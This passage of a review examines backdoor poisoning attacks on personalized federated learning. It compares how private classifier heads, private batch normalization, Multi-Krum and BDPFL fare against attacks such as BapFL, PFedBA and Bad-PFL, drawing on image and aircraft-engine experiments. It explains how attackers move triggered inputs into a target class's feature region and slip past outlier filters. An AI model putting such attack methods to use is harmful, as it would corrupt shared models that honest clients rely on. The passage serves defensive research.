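| Small network | BadNet | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 | 74.4, 76.0 |
| Small network | Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 | 74.5, 76.1 |
| ResNet-18 | BadNet | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 | 78.1, 80.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 | 78.1, 81.1 |

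Training the old head further made almost no difference, so the random restart is necessary. After Simple-Tuning, models trained with Ditto came within four points of these results.

Simple-Tuning worked well on the small network, but on ResNet-18 the attacks still succeeded 39% to 47% of the time. FedRep did much better on ResNet-18, probably because of how the attacker trains the extractor. Under full sharing, the malicious client trains it against the same head as everyone else. It can therefore make the extractor give triggered images the features that the shared head classifies as trucks, and a new head will classify them the same way. With private heads, the attacker can only train against its own head, which may classify those features differently from an honest client's head.

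*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested Simple-Tuning on MNIST models that had private heads from the start. Simple-Tuning more than halved the success rates of three ordinary attacks, from 14.4% to 5.1% for plain data poisoning, from 37.2% to 17.9% for an attack that scaled up its updates, and from 21.9% to 10.6% for one that split the trigger among several clients. Clean accuracy stayed above 98%. Simple-Tuning did little against the attack that Ye and colleagues had designed for private heads.

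### When 90% of clients are malicious

Most robust aggregation rules need an honest majority of clients. Keeping the classifier heads private may not require one, because the server never averages them. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense based on this idea.

They began by training a clean model and a backdoored model on MNIST, using LeNet, a small convolutional network. They then cut each model into an extractor and a head and tested all four combinations. The attack success rates were:

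| | Clean extractor | Backdoored extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean head | 10% | 10% |
| Backdoored head | 100% | 100% |

The attacker's label was 0, and about a tenth of the test images are zeros, so 10% means the backdoor had no effect. Clean accuracy was 98% or 99% in every combination. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

The backdoored head worked perfectly even with a clean extractor, so an ordinary extractor must already pass on enough information to detect a small white square. But the design of the LeNet experiment made this outcome more likely, because the head contained two of the network's four layers and could do much of the recognition itself. A head rarely works with an extractor from an unrelated network, so the high clean accuracy of the mixed models suggests that the two original models were closely related, and their extractors may have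 differed little. The experiment shows where ordinary training put the backdoor, but an attacker might be able to put one in the extractor deliberately.

The defense follows the same procedure as FedPer, in which clients upload the extractor and keep the head. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 100 clients, 30 of whom took part in each round, and quite uneven data (α = 0.2). Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their images. The table gives attack success rates when 90% of clients are malicious. In the FLTrust defense, the server compares clients' updates with one computed from its own clean data.

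| Dataset and attack | Full sharing | FLTrust | Private heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel pattern | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel pattern | 35% | 11% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel pattern | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 46% | 1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case aircraft labelled as trucks | 84% | 85% | 47% |

Private heads did at least as well as FLTrust in every row and needed no clean data on the server. Under the pixel-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, they also kept clean accuracy at 76%, compared with 65% for full sharing under the same attack and 79% for full sharing without an attack. On MNIST, private heads were three points less accurate than full sharing, because so little of the small network was shared.

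The MNIST result is the most convincing because the attack succeeded completely without a defense. The pixel-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 was surprisingly weak, reaching only 35% under full sharing with 90% of clients malicious, whereas Dao and colleagues measured 58.2% in their long attack with 10% malicious. Its reduction to 5% is therefore weaker evidence of how well private heads would withstand a strong attack.

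The edge-case attack still succeeded 47% of the time. It uses unfamiliar aircraft rather than an added pattern that an honest client's head could ignore. The head has to assign each aircraft to some class, and nine-tenths of the clients have been training the extractor to make such aircraft look like trucks. Qin and colleagues found that FedRep kept the edge-case attack's success rate below 10% when one client was malicious. The number of attackers therefore probably still matters when heads are private, even though clients don't combine their heads.

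### Private batch normalization is a less reliable defense

FedBN shares the head, so a private head can't explain its protection in Qin and colleagues' experiments. They argue that differences between clients' private normalization layers stop the trigger from activating the same neurons on every client.

For example, suppose the trigger gives one channel a normalized value of 3. The malicious client's layer has a scale γ of 1 and a shift β of 0, so it outputs 3. An honest client's layer has γ = 0.5 and β = −2, so it outputs −0.5. The next step in these networks is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the trigger's signal doesn't reach the honest client's later layers.

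Qin and colleagues then kept only some of the normalization values private. Keeping just γ and β private protected even better than FedBN. Keeping just the running averages private was least effective, and the Blended attack reached 90% on ResNet-18. This makes sense because the running averages matter only at test time, so when only they are private, the shared parameters train just as they would under full sharing.

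The protection also depends on clients having different data. When Qin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among clients, FedBN no longer protected ResNet-18 from the Blended attack, probably because the clients' normalization layers were too similar. This dependence makes the defense hard to rely on, since the server cannot see whether the clients' data differ enough.

Ye and colleagues disagree that FedBN protects clients at all. They attacked full sharing, FedBN and FedPer on three datasets and found that FedPer was very resistant, but that FedBN offered "negligible defense". Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026), in *DCInject*, also measured high success rates for the BadNet attack on FedBN. All three studies used α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but they differed in other ways:

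| | Qin and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Birhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 of 100 | 2 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
| Malicious share of updates | 1% | 40% once the attack began | about 10% |
| Network | ResNet-18 and a small network | VGG11 | ResNet-10 |
| Attack success with FedBN on CIFAR-10 | below 20% on ResNet-18 | close to full sharing | 94.9% |

The amount of malicious training is the most likely cause of the disagreement. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, both attackers took part in every round alongside only three honest clients. The attackers also waited until the model's accuracy had levelled off, so honest updates were no longer changing the model much.

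The networks may also have contributed. ResNet-18 has about 20 batch-normalization layers, each of which could block the trigger. Ye and colleagues describe their networks as convolutional and fully connected layers and do not mention batch normalization. Without batch-normalization layers, FedBN is identical to full sharing. Birhan and colleagues used ResNets, which normally have these layers, so their absence cannot explain that result, but the study did not report full sharing for comparison. None of the three studies varied only the number of attackers against FedBN, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

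A fourth set of results probably shouldn't count as evidence for Ye and colleagues, though it seems to support them. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) compares ten personalization methods, and its figures for FedBN are almost the same as those for fine-tuning a fully shared model. On CIFAR-10, the two methods match to one decimal place in both clean accuracy and attack success, without an attack and under three of the five earlier attacks tested. Separate training runs would rarely match this closely if the methods differed at all. FedBN keeps normalization layers private, but this probably had no effect in those runs, perhaps because the network had no such layers.

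### Private heads against more attackers

The FedRep results in *Lurking in the shadows* do not have this problem, and they are much worse than those of Qin and colleagues. The experiments had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Malicious clients poisoned a quarter of their images with a square pattern in the middle. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for fine-tuning after full sharing and for FedRep on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

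| Attack | CIFAR-10, full sharing | CIFAR-10, FedRep | Fashion-MNIST, full sharing | Fashion-MNIST, FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several clients train on poisoned data | 43.7 | 59.8 | 49.6 | 29.1 |
| Updates multiplied by 20 | 44.4 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Updates kept close to the shared model | 44.5 | 51.3 | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Changes only parameters that honest clients change little | 47.3 | 55.9 | 48.2 | 16.5 |
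| Optimized trigger | 64.3 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

On CIFAR-10, FedRep was more vulnerable than full sharing to four of the five attacks. On CIFAR-100, the same four attacks succeeded against FedRep between 79.5% and 88.3% of the time. These were all general-purpose attacks, not designed to get past private heads.

FedRep did better on Fashion-MNIST, usually reducing attack success substantially. The clients' data were more uneven there (α = 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR-10), so their heads probably differed more. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation, which attributes FedPer's resistance to differences between malicious and honest heads. These differences come partly from the clients' data and partly from the poisoned images, which push the attacker's head further from the honest ones. But the experiments also used a different network for each dataset, so uneven data may not be the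 whole reason.

Ye and colleagues varied the unevenness directly. When clients were more similar (α = 3 instead of 0.5), the success rate of the attack that scaled up its updates rose from 37.2% to 55.1% on MNIST but fell from about 23% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10.

The number of attackers had a clearer effect. When Ye and colleagues increased the malicious clients from two to five, the scaled attack's success rate rose to 56.8% on MNIST and 48.0% on CIFAR-10. Both settings had two malicious clients in each round, so the attackers' share of the updates did not grow. The attack possibly improved because each malicious client has its own head. Five attackers train the extractor against five heads rather than two, and a trigger that works with more heads is more likely to work with an honest client's head.

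The larger number of attackers in the later experiments can't fully explain why their results for FedRep on CIFAR-10 are so different from those of Qin and colleagues, since full sharing did worse against Qin and colleagues' one attacker than against the later experiments' ten. The trigger's size and position, the network and the training schedule also differed. FedRep allowed 11% to 74% success in one setup and less than 20% in another, so a low rate in a single benchmark is weak evidence that keeping the classifier private will protect a new system.

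### A test on aircraft engines

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classification. But Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a private head in a model that predicts how many flights a jet engine has left and whether it will fail within 30 flights. Each of the four clients, representing aircraft operators, had sensor records from 50 simulated engines. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types.

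Under FedRep, clients kept the two output layers private (130 of the network's 30,018 parameters) and shared the rest. This was the best method for honest clients with different faults. It closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between training alone and training on pooled data, while plain full sharing closed none of it.

One client was malicious and took part in every round. In 30% of its training examples, it changed the last reading of a compressor temperature sensor to an unusually low value and relabelled the engine as healthy. The attack succeeded if the model reported an engine close to failure as safe when that reading was altered. Such an error could lead an airline to keep flying a dangerous engine.

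With full sharing, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, averaged over five training runs. With FedRep, it succeeded 63.3% of the time on honest clients and 61.6% on the attacker's own model. The honest clients' heads therefore gave no more protection than the attacker's head, unlike in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

Mitra and colleagues explain that the poison was in the shared extractor, so every private head received poisoned features. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues also found the trigger in the shared features. The task may be part of the reason, since all clients have to recognize the same warning signs of failure, so their heads probably rely on similar features. If an attacker trains the extractor to hide those signs when the temperature reading is low, any client's head will report that the engine is safe. The trigger alone did not fool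 the model. With full sharing and Krum, which usually rejected the malicious update, the success rate was 6.4%, and it was zero in two of the five runs.

The attacker also supplied a quarter of all updates, compared with 1% in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Qin and colleagues. When Mitra and colleagues increased the number of clients from four to six, attack success under full sharing fell from 94.9% to 45.8%. They did not report a six-client result for FedRep without Krum, so it isn't clear how much of its failure was due to the small number of clients.

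The average of 63.3% also hides very large differences between runs. Mitra and colleagues kept the model from whichever round had the best score on the test engines, and that round varied:

| Run | Round kept | Attack success on honest clients (%) | Attack success on the attacker's model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 45 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 35 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
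| 5 | 21 | 59.9 | 48.1 |

They conclude that FedRep's apparent improvement over full sharing came from stopping some runs before the backdoor had fully developed. The second run fits this explanation well, but the fourth and fifth had nearly the same attack success rate despite stopping 14 rounds apart. Measuring attack success throughout each run would be a better test than comparing five runs that stopped at different times.

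Mitra and colleagues then used Krum to combine the shared extractors and kept the heads private. The attack success rate on honest clients fell to 2.8%, while the average error in predicting an engine's remaining life rose from 15.8 to 17.6 flights. The attack success rate was almost the same on the attacker's own model, 2.7%, so the improvement came from keeping the poison out of the extractor.

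## Can an attacker poison the shared features themselves?

A trigger fails against a private head only if the extractor gives triggered inputs features that the head has never learned to use. But a malicious client helps train the extractor. If the client can train it to give a triggered image of a horse the features of a truck, every honest client's head that recognizes trucks will classify the image as a truck. Several attacks based on this idea have succeeded more than 90% of the time against private heads, although the figures vary with the data and between research groups.

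### Why different heads make the same mistake

Suppose an extractor reduces each photograph to two numbers, one for wheels and one for legs. Trucks land near (3, 1) and horses near (1, 3). Two honest clients have trained different heads. Client A's head answers "truck" when wheels > legs, and client B's head does so when 2 × wheels − legs > 3. Both are right about ordinary trucks and horses. Their answers for a triggered horse depend on where the poisoned extractor puts it:

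| Features of the triggered horse | Client A's answer | Client B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), among the horses | horse | horse |
| (2, 1.5), between the two groups | truck | horse |
| (3, 1), among the trucks | truck | truck |

The difference between the heads protects client B in the middle row but protects neither client in the bottom row. Neither client can fix this by changing its head, because a head that didn't classify (3, 1) as "truck" would misclassify real trucks. A new head trained on clean photographs also learns to classify (3, 1) as "truck".

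Older attacks rarely achieve the outcome in the bottom row because, as Ye and colleagues explain, poisoned images make the attacker's head differ from the honest clients' heads, and uneven data across clients make the heads differ further. An attack avoids both problems if it moves the features of triggered images into a region that every head assigns to the target class.

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bad-PFL* that attackers can plant a backdoor in the shared extractor even when honest clients' private heads don't respond to it. They took models trained with FedRep, which keeps the head private, under two older attacks that had succeeded 28% and 20% of the time. They then froze the extractor and briefly trained only the head on a mix of clean and triggered images, which raised attack success to 99% and 96%. The same retraining on unpoisoned models gave about 11%, so the backdoor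 was already in the extractor.

That result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose backdoored head worked perfectly with a clean extractor. But their head contained half of the network's layers, so it could do much more than a small classifier trained for 15 steps.

### Attacks that allow for private heads

Ye and colleagues designed an attack called BapFL to overcome both kinds of difference between heads. They tested it on FedPer, with two malicious clients among 50. The attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on MNIST, 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. The best older attack's success rates were 57, 42 and 36 percentage points lower. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.6%, about the same as under the older attacks, so a client checking its accuracy would not notice the attack.

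They also ran a version of the attack that dealt only with the distortion of the attacker's own head. It reached 78.5% on MNIST, compared with 14.4% for plain data poisoning. Allowing for differences in clients' data added about 15 points. In this experiment, then, private heads appeared strong mostly because the attacker made a mistake, and much less because the honest clients varied.

Uneven data still matter. The table gives BapFL's success rates in percent. A smaller α means more uneven data, and the last column uses α = 0.5.

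| Dataset | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 3 | Only one malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.8 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 89.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35.6 | 80.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.3 | 58.9 | 68.3 | 53.5 |

At α = 0.1, many clients have few or no images of the target class. A head trained on almost no trucks has no well-defined region of feature space for them, so moving a horse's features to where trucks lie has little effect. This probably explains part of the drop to 18.3% on CIFAR-10. The clients protected this way are the ones whose models can't recognize the target class properly.

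*Lurking in the shadows* presents an attack called PFedBA. Honest clients normally weaken a backdoor when they train on clean data, but PFedBA prevents this by making learning the backdoor resemble learning the ordinary task. In the experiments, ten of the 100 clients were malicious and ten clients were drawn at random each round, so about one attacker took part per round. Accuracy on clean data under FedRep stayed within half a point of its level without an attack.

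Fan and colleagues' attack, Bad-PFL, exploits features that clean images of the target class already contain. If the target class is trucks, an honest client links those features to the target label whenever it trains on its own truck images. Their experiments also used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients taking part in each round. The table shows the success rates of the three attacks against private heads, in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and N-BaIoT contains network traffic from nine internet-connected devices.

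| Dataset | BapFL | PFedBA | Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.9 | 93.3 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.9 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | not tested | 99.9 | 94.8 |
| SVHN | not tested | not tested | 97.4 |
| N-BaIoT | not tested | 100 | not tested |

The Fashion-MNIST figure for PFedBA comes from data with α = 0.1, where BapFL reached only 35.6%, so very uneven data don't protect against every attack. The high averages also reflect success against most clients. On CIFAR-10, Bad-PFL's success rate fell below 90% for only two of the clients that used FedRep.

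The successes in the last two columns may not all be due to backdoors. Both attacks fit their triggers to the current model, and Dao and colleagues found that such triggers can succeed up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. Bad-PFL is the more doubtful case, because Fan and colleagues argue that clean training is enough to create the weakness it uses. Running the same trigger against models trained without any malicious client would show how much the poisoning contributed, but Fan and colleagues do not report that test. A wrong label is equally harmful to the model's users either way, but the difference matters when choosing a defense, because filtering out malicious updates cannot remove a weakness that honest clients produce.

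Keeping heads private sometimes protected clients less than keeping batch normalization private. On CIFAR-10, the Bad-PFL attack succeeded 98.0% of the time against FedRep, which keeps heads private, and 82.2% against FedBN, which keeps batch normalization private. Fan and colleagues suggest that clients with a common extractor learn more similar features, which the attacker can exploit on all of them. The gap nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN the attack succeeded slightly more often against FedBN.

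DCInject, a newer attack by Birhan and colleagues, alters an image's frequencies, which changes the whole image. Its success rate was 96.8% on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on SVHN and 100% on German traffic signs. These figures are weak evidence about private heads, because Birhan and colleagues measured them on FedBN, where clients share the head. The older BadNet attack reached 94.9% on CIFAR-10 in the same setting, so DCInject's advantage was about two points, less than the spread the paper reports for either attack.

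DCInject was more distinctive in how well it withstood I-BAU, a method that searches a trained model for backdoor-like weaknesses and trains them away. On a ResNet-10 network, I-BAU cut BadNet's success rate from 98.1% to 9.5%, but the two versions of DCInject still succeeded 66.4% and 88.8% of the time.

### Older attacks give conflicting results

Attacks that don't account for private heads also vary in success between papers. The table compares three studies of older attacks against FedRep on CIFAR-10, all with α set to 0.5.

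| | Qin and colleagues | *Lurking in the shadows* | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Malicious share of updates | 1% | about 10% | about 10% |
| What the attacker controls | its data | its data and training | its data and training |
| Attack success | below 20% | 11% to 74% | 13% to 28% |

The number of attackers and their greater control don't seem enough to explain the difference between the first two columns. Fan and colleagues used as many attackers as *Lurking in the shadows* and gave them as much control, yet their results are much closer to those of Qin and colleagues.

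Three attacks appear in both of the later studies. The one that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change succeeded 55.9% of the time in *Lurking in the shadows* and 28.4% in Fan and colleagues' tests. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 82.0% against 19.8%. The attack that keeps its updates close to the shared model also succeeded more often in *Lurking in the shadows* on CIFAR-10, at 51.3% against 20.3%. But scaling up the updates worked better in Fan and colleagues' tests, at 23.4% against 11.3% in *Lurking in the shadows*.

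The models must have been quite different, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 78% in *Lurking in the shadows* and below 50% in Fan and colleagues' experiments. More uneven data could raise accuracy, because each client would have fewer classes to tell apart, but it should also make the heads differ more and the attack less successful. A larger network or longer training seems a more likely explanation for the higher accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that the success rate of the attack on seldom-changed parameters against FedRep rose from 28.4% to 46.5% when they replaced ResNet-10 with the deeper ResNet-34. Network size could therefore account for part of the disagreement, perhaps a large part.

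The results for the newer attacks are no more consistent across papers. BapFL succeeded 22.8% of the time when Fan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and let clients retrain their heads, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured 88.7% against the same defense on MNIST. In Fan and colleagues' test, PFedBA reached 42.4% and their own attack reached 88.8%. Researchers usually spend more effort on making their own attack work than on tuning a rival's, so a low figure for a rival's attack is weak evidence that a defense stops it.

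### Which defenses survive an attack adapted to them?

Since the poison is in the shared part, the server can look for it there. One such defense, Multi-Krum, averages the updates that lie closest to one another. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it cut BapFL's success rate on MNIST from 94.2% to 9.2% and that of three older attacks to below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Ye and colleagues gave the server considerable help by setting Multi-Krum to average exactly three updates, the number of honest clients among the five in each round. Even so, Krum's guarantee did not apply. Blanchard and colleagues require 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which fails with two malicious clients among five because 6 is not less than 5. When Ye and colleagues made the attack's updates less conspicuous, its success rate rose back to 70.6%.

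In the aircraft-engine experiment of Mitra and colleagues, Krum and private heads together reduced attack success to 2.8%, but this result is open to a similar doubt. With one malicious client among four, Krum again had no guarantee, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Mitra and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which attackers poisoned only a few critical layers, succeeded up to 97% of the time and evaded Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME. They expect their own filter would probably fail against such an attacker.

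PFedBA and Bad-PFL got past Multi-Krum without any special change. Against FedRep on CIFAR-10 with this defense, PFedBA still succeeded 99.2% of the time and Bad-PFL 96.2%. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the defense also lowered clean accuracy from about 80% to 70%. They had configured it for one malicious update per round, but with ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients drawn at random each round, about a quarter of rounds would contain two or more. That may have weakened the defense a little, but it can hardly explain why attack success fell by less than two points.

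The median halved BapFL's success rate on MNIST to 46.8%. A trimmed mean that dropped the two highest and two lowest values reduced it to 52.9%. With five updates, both methods keep only the middle value, so the six-point difference gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

Clients can also defend themselves after training by discarding the head and training a new one on clean data, as in Qin and colleagues' Simple-Tuning. As the example with wheels and legs suggests, this does not help much once triggered images have the target's features. BapFL still succeeded 88.7% of the time on MNIST against this defense. Other clean-up methods try to reconstruct the trigger or copy attention patterns from a clean model. On Fashion-MNIST with FedRep, PFedBA still succeeded 77.3% of the time against a method of the first kind and 85.4% against one of the second.

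*BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the best figures. Each client trains two complete models, exchanging one with the server and keeping the other private, and each model learns partly by imitating the other. The server never averages the private model's parameters, so poison can reach that model only through imitation. The method restricts this route in two ways.

1. The private model pays less attention to the shared model's deeper layers, where Zhu and colleagues expect backdoors to be. Layer *l* gets the weight 1/(1 + γ*l*), so with γ = 1 the first layer counts for 0.5 and the ninth for 0.1.
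2. The two models compare heatmaps of the image regions that led to their predictions. A poisoned model may concentrate on the trigger, while a model trained on clean data concentrates on the object. Matching the heatmaps pulls the poisoned model back towards the object.

In the tests, three malicious clients took part in every round alongside seven honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced BapFL's success rate from 63.9% to 1.3% and PFedBA's from 100% to 6.2%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Without the heatmaps, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded 13% to 16% of the time, rather than 2% to 5%, and clean accuracy was five to ten points lower.

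Clients upload a complete model and also have to train a second one, so this defense is no longer partial sharing. A heatmap can expose a model that responds to a strange patch in the corner, but it may not expose one that responds to ordinary truck features, as in Bad-PFL. Zhu and colleagues did not include Bad-PFL in their main comparison. They did test some attacks that try to keep a poisoned model's heatmaps close to a clean model's, which they describe as similar to adaptive attacks. An attacker that knows the whole defense and trains against it would be a harder test.

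The table collects the main results, with attack success in percent.

| Defense | Attack and dataset | Without defense | With defense | Attack adapted to this defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | BapFL, MNIST | 94.2 | 9.2 | No |
| Multi-Krum | BapFL, MNIST | 94.2 | 70.6 | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | PFedBA, CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 99.2 | Only to outlier filters in general |
| Multi-Krum | Bad-PFL, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 96.2 | No |
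| New head | BapFL, MNIST | 94.2 | 88.7 | No |
| New head | Bad-PFL, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 88.8 | No |
| BDPFL | BapFL, CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 1.3 | No |
| BDPFL | PFedBA, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 6.2 | No |

Only one row includes an attack redesigned for the specific defense, and that attack removed most of the protection. BDPFL's two low figures are encouraging, but so was Multi-Krum's 9.2%, and BDPFL's figures may not hold against an attack designed for it.

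### Are the assumed attackers realistic?

Even if these numbers are right, they may not matter outside a laboratory. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made the best-known case for this doubt in 2022, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production systems. One of their complaints is that papers assume too many malicious clients. Ten out of 100 clients is the same share as 100,000 phones in a keyboard app with a million users.

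This objection applies especially to Ye and colleagues' main experiment, because both malicious clients took part in every round. They supplied 40% of the updates, but would have supplied 4% on average if the server had drawn five of the 50 clients at random. Ye and colleagues also tested less frequent attacks, and found that BapFL remained effective when the attackers acted every eighth round but weakened considerably when they acted every sixteenth. Combining BapFL with scaled-up updates brought the success rate for attacks every sixteenth round back up to 83.6% on MNIST and 46.3% on CIFAR-10, with the attackers supplying only 2.5% of all updates. However, scaling makes updates larger, so norm clipping can limit them more easily.

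Fan and colleagues measured a 94.0% success rate for Bad-PFL with only one malicious client among 100, which the server would select about once in ten rounds. The share of malicious updates was the same in Qin and colleagues' experiments, where private heads seemed to protect well. However, Bad-PFL may owe less of its success to poisoning than the other attacks do, so the figure doesn't prove that one client can plant a strong backdoor. Fan and colleagues' results are also not entirely consistent, since success was lower, at 85.9%, with ten malicious clients among 200, which is five times the share.

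Qin and colleagues let the attacker change only its own data, which any phone user can do by typing or photographing whatever they like. The newer attacks also require control over how the client trains, so the attacker would have to tamper with the software. They do not require access to the server or to other clients' data and heads. Locking down an app's training code may stop most people, but a hospital or company that runs its own training already has the control these attacks need.

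*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) offers a reply to these criticisms. It deliberately assumes an attacker with full information, because a defense that holds against such an attacker will also hold against a more realistic one. This is true as long as the realistic attacker can't do anything that the assumed one couldn't. The paper's adapted attacks broke existing defenses with only one or two malicious clients among 20. The argument is a good reason to test defenses harshly, but it doesn't show that such an attacker is likely, and a defense that fails the test could still be good enough for a large app with few malicious users.

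The risk of poisoning therefore largely depends on the size of the federation. A keyboard company can reasonably argue that no attacker will control a tenth of the phones it trains on. But if four airlines train an engine model together, a single dishonest or hacked member would make up a quarter of the clients, take part in every round and fully control its own training.

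## Does sharing fewer layers or parameters weaken poisoning?

A malicious client can change the shared model only through the parameters it sends, so smaller uploads should limit its influence. Clients can share fewer layers and keep the rest private throughout training. They can also send a different subset of parameters each round, picked at random or by size, so every parameter may eventually be shared. Sharing fewer layers reduced backdoors in two experiments. Sending random subsets helps against random noise, though less than a median does, and sending only the largest changes may make attackers harder to detect.

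### How many layers to share

In a test on CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues had clients share between four and ten layers of VGG11, an image network with eight convolutional and three fully connected layers. Sharing more layers made backdoors more successful, but sharing too few made the model much less accurate. Six seemed the best compromise. Sharing six layers instead of seven cut the success rates of older attacks by more than 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

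Ye and colleagues also used six shared layers in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, so the private part was much larger than a final classifier. In the standard VGG11, the first six layers have 4.5 million parameters, and the next two alone have 4.7 million. The large private part may partly explain why older attacks did poorly there, and they would probably do better against clients that keep only the last layer private. BapFL reached its 58.9% despite the larger private part.

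A larger private part probably helps because the poisoned features have to mislead several layers trained only on clean data, instead of just one.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with MobileNet on CIFAR-10 when 90% of clients were malicious:

| Layers shared | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success on honest clients (%) | Attack success on malicious clients' own models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
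| 10 | 77.0 | 11.0 | 45.5 |
| 11 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |
| 12 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 76.9 |
| 13 (classifier) | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the first three rows, as in VGG11, a single layer makes a large difference to attack success. Sharing the twelfth layer raised attack success from 11% to 37% and improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. Success on the attackers' own models also rose, from 46% to 77%, so the honest clients' private layers don't explain the whole increase.

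The last row doesn't fit the trend that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which sharing more layers raises both accuracy and attack success. If clients in that row share the classifier as well, it is full sharing, for which the same paper reports 35% attack success and 65% clean accuracy. If only the classifier is private, the attackers' classifiers would still have trained on the trigger, so a success rate of zero on their own models is implausible. The row's accuracy is close to the 79% that the paper reports without an attack, so this may be an attack-free run included for reference. Even then, a model that misclassifies 22% of images should give the attacker's label to a few of them, so the zeros may mean that nobody measured attack success.

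The row for 12 layers is more important because its 37% is no better than full sharing, so keeping a very small part private gave no protection here. The 5% that Zhang and colleagues report for the same attack in their main comparison matches none of the rows, so it is unclear where they divided the network. They advise choosing the dividing point separately for each network instead of always sharing the whole extractor.

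### Sending a random subset each round

Partial-sharing online federated learning (PSO-Fed) keeps no parameter permanently private. Its original purpose was to save bandwidth, but Lari, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Resilience in Online Federated Learning* that it also weakens poisoning without adding computation for clients.

"Online" means that each client learns from a stream of examples. The analysis assumes linear regression, in which each example has an input vector **x** and a response *y* = **w**·**x** + noise, and all clients are trying to estimate the same **w**. The model has *D* parameters, and a client exchanges *M* of them per round:

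1. The server sends a selected client the current values of *M* randomly chosen parameters. The client loads these and keeps its own values for the rest.
2. The client predicts the response for its newest example and adjusts all *D* parameters slightly to reduce the error.
3. It uploads *M* parameters from a new random choice.
4. For each client, the server fills in the missing parameters with its own current values. It then takes a plain average.

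Clients that the server doesn't select keep learning from their own data.

In the attack, a malicious client sometimes adds random noise **δ** to what it sends. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² for each parameter. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, calculate its expected energy, meaning its expected squared length. This is the sum of the variances of the parameters sent. If **S** sets the parameters that the client doesn't send to zero, then

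$$\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 = D\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 = M\sigma^2$$

so partial sharing multiplies the energy by *M*/*D*. In their simulations, the model had 50 parameters, clients sent 15, and σ² was 0.1. The energy of one attack therefore fell from 5.0 to 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the noise doesn't depend on which parameters the client sends. But a malicious client knows which 15 it will send and can add stronger noise to them. A variance of 0.33 brings the energy back to 5.0. Lari and colleagues don't study attackers that adapt to the selection, leaving them for future work.

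The 2024 paper also proves that, with a small enough step size, the estimates still converge to the right values on average. The condition on the step size doesn't depend on *M*, so the guarantee applies to full sharing too. It is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because noise with mean zero cancels out over many rounds anyway. The result would not hold if a malicious client always pushed in the same direction.

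In simulations, Lari and colleagues found PSO-Fed more resilient to these attacks than existing algorithms. They also found that under attack it has an optimal step size, below which its final error rises, whereas for other algorithms smaller steps always give a lower final error. Clients probably correct the damage too slowly when steps are very small.

### Does the honest signal shrink too?

Because the server counts missing parameters as unchanged, partial sharing also reduces what honest clients contribute. Suppose ten clients would each raise a parameter by 0.1. Under full sharing, it rises by 0.1. If only three of them send it, it rises by 0.03, or 30% as much. The noise shrinks less, because its energy falls to 30% and its typical size therefore falls only to √0.3, or about 55%. Relative to the honest change, the noise is almost twice as large as under full sharing.

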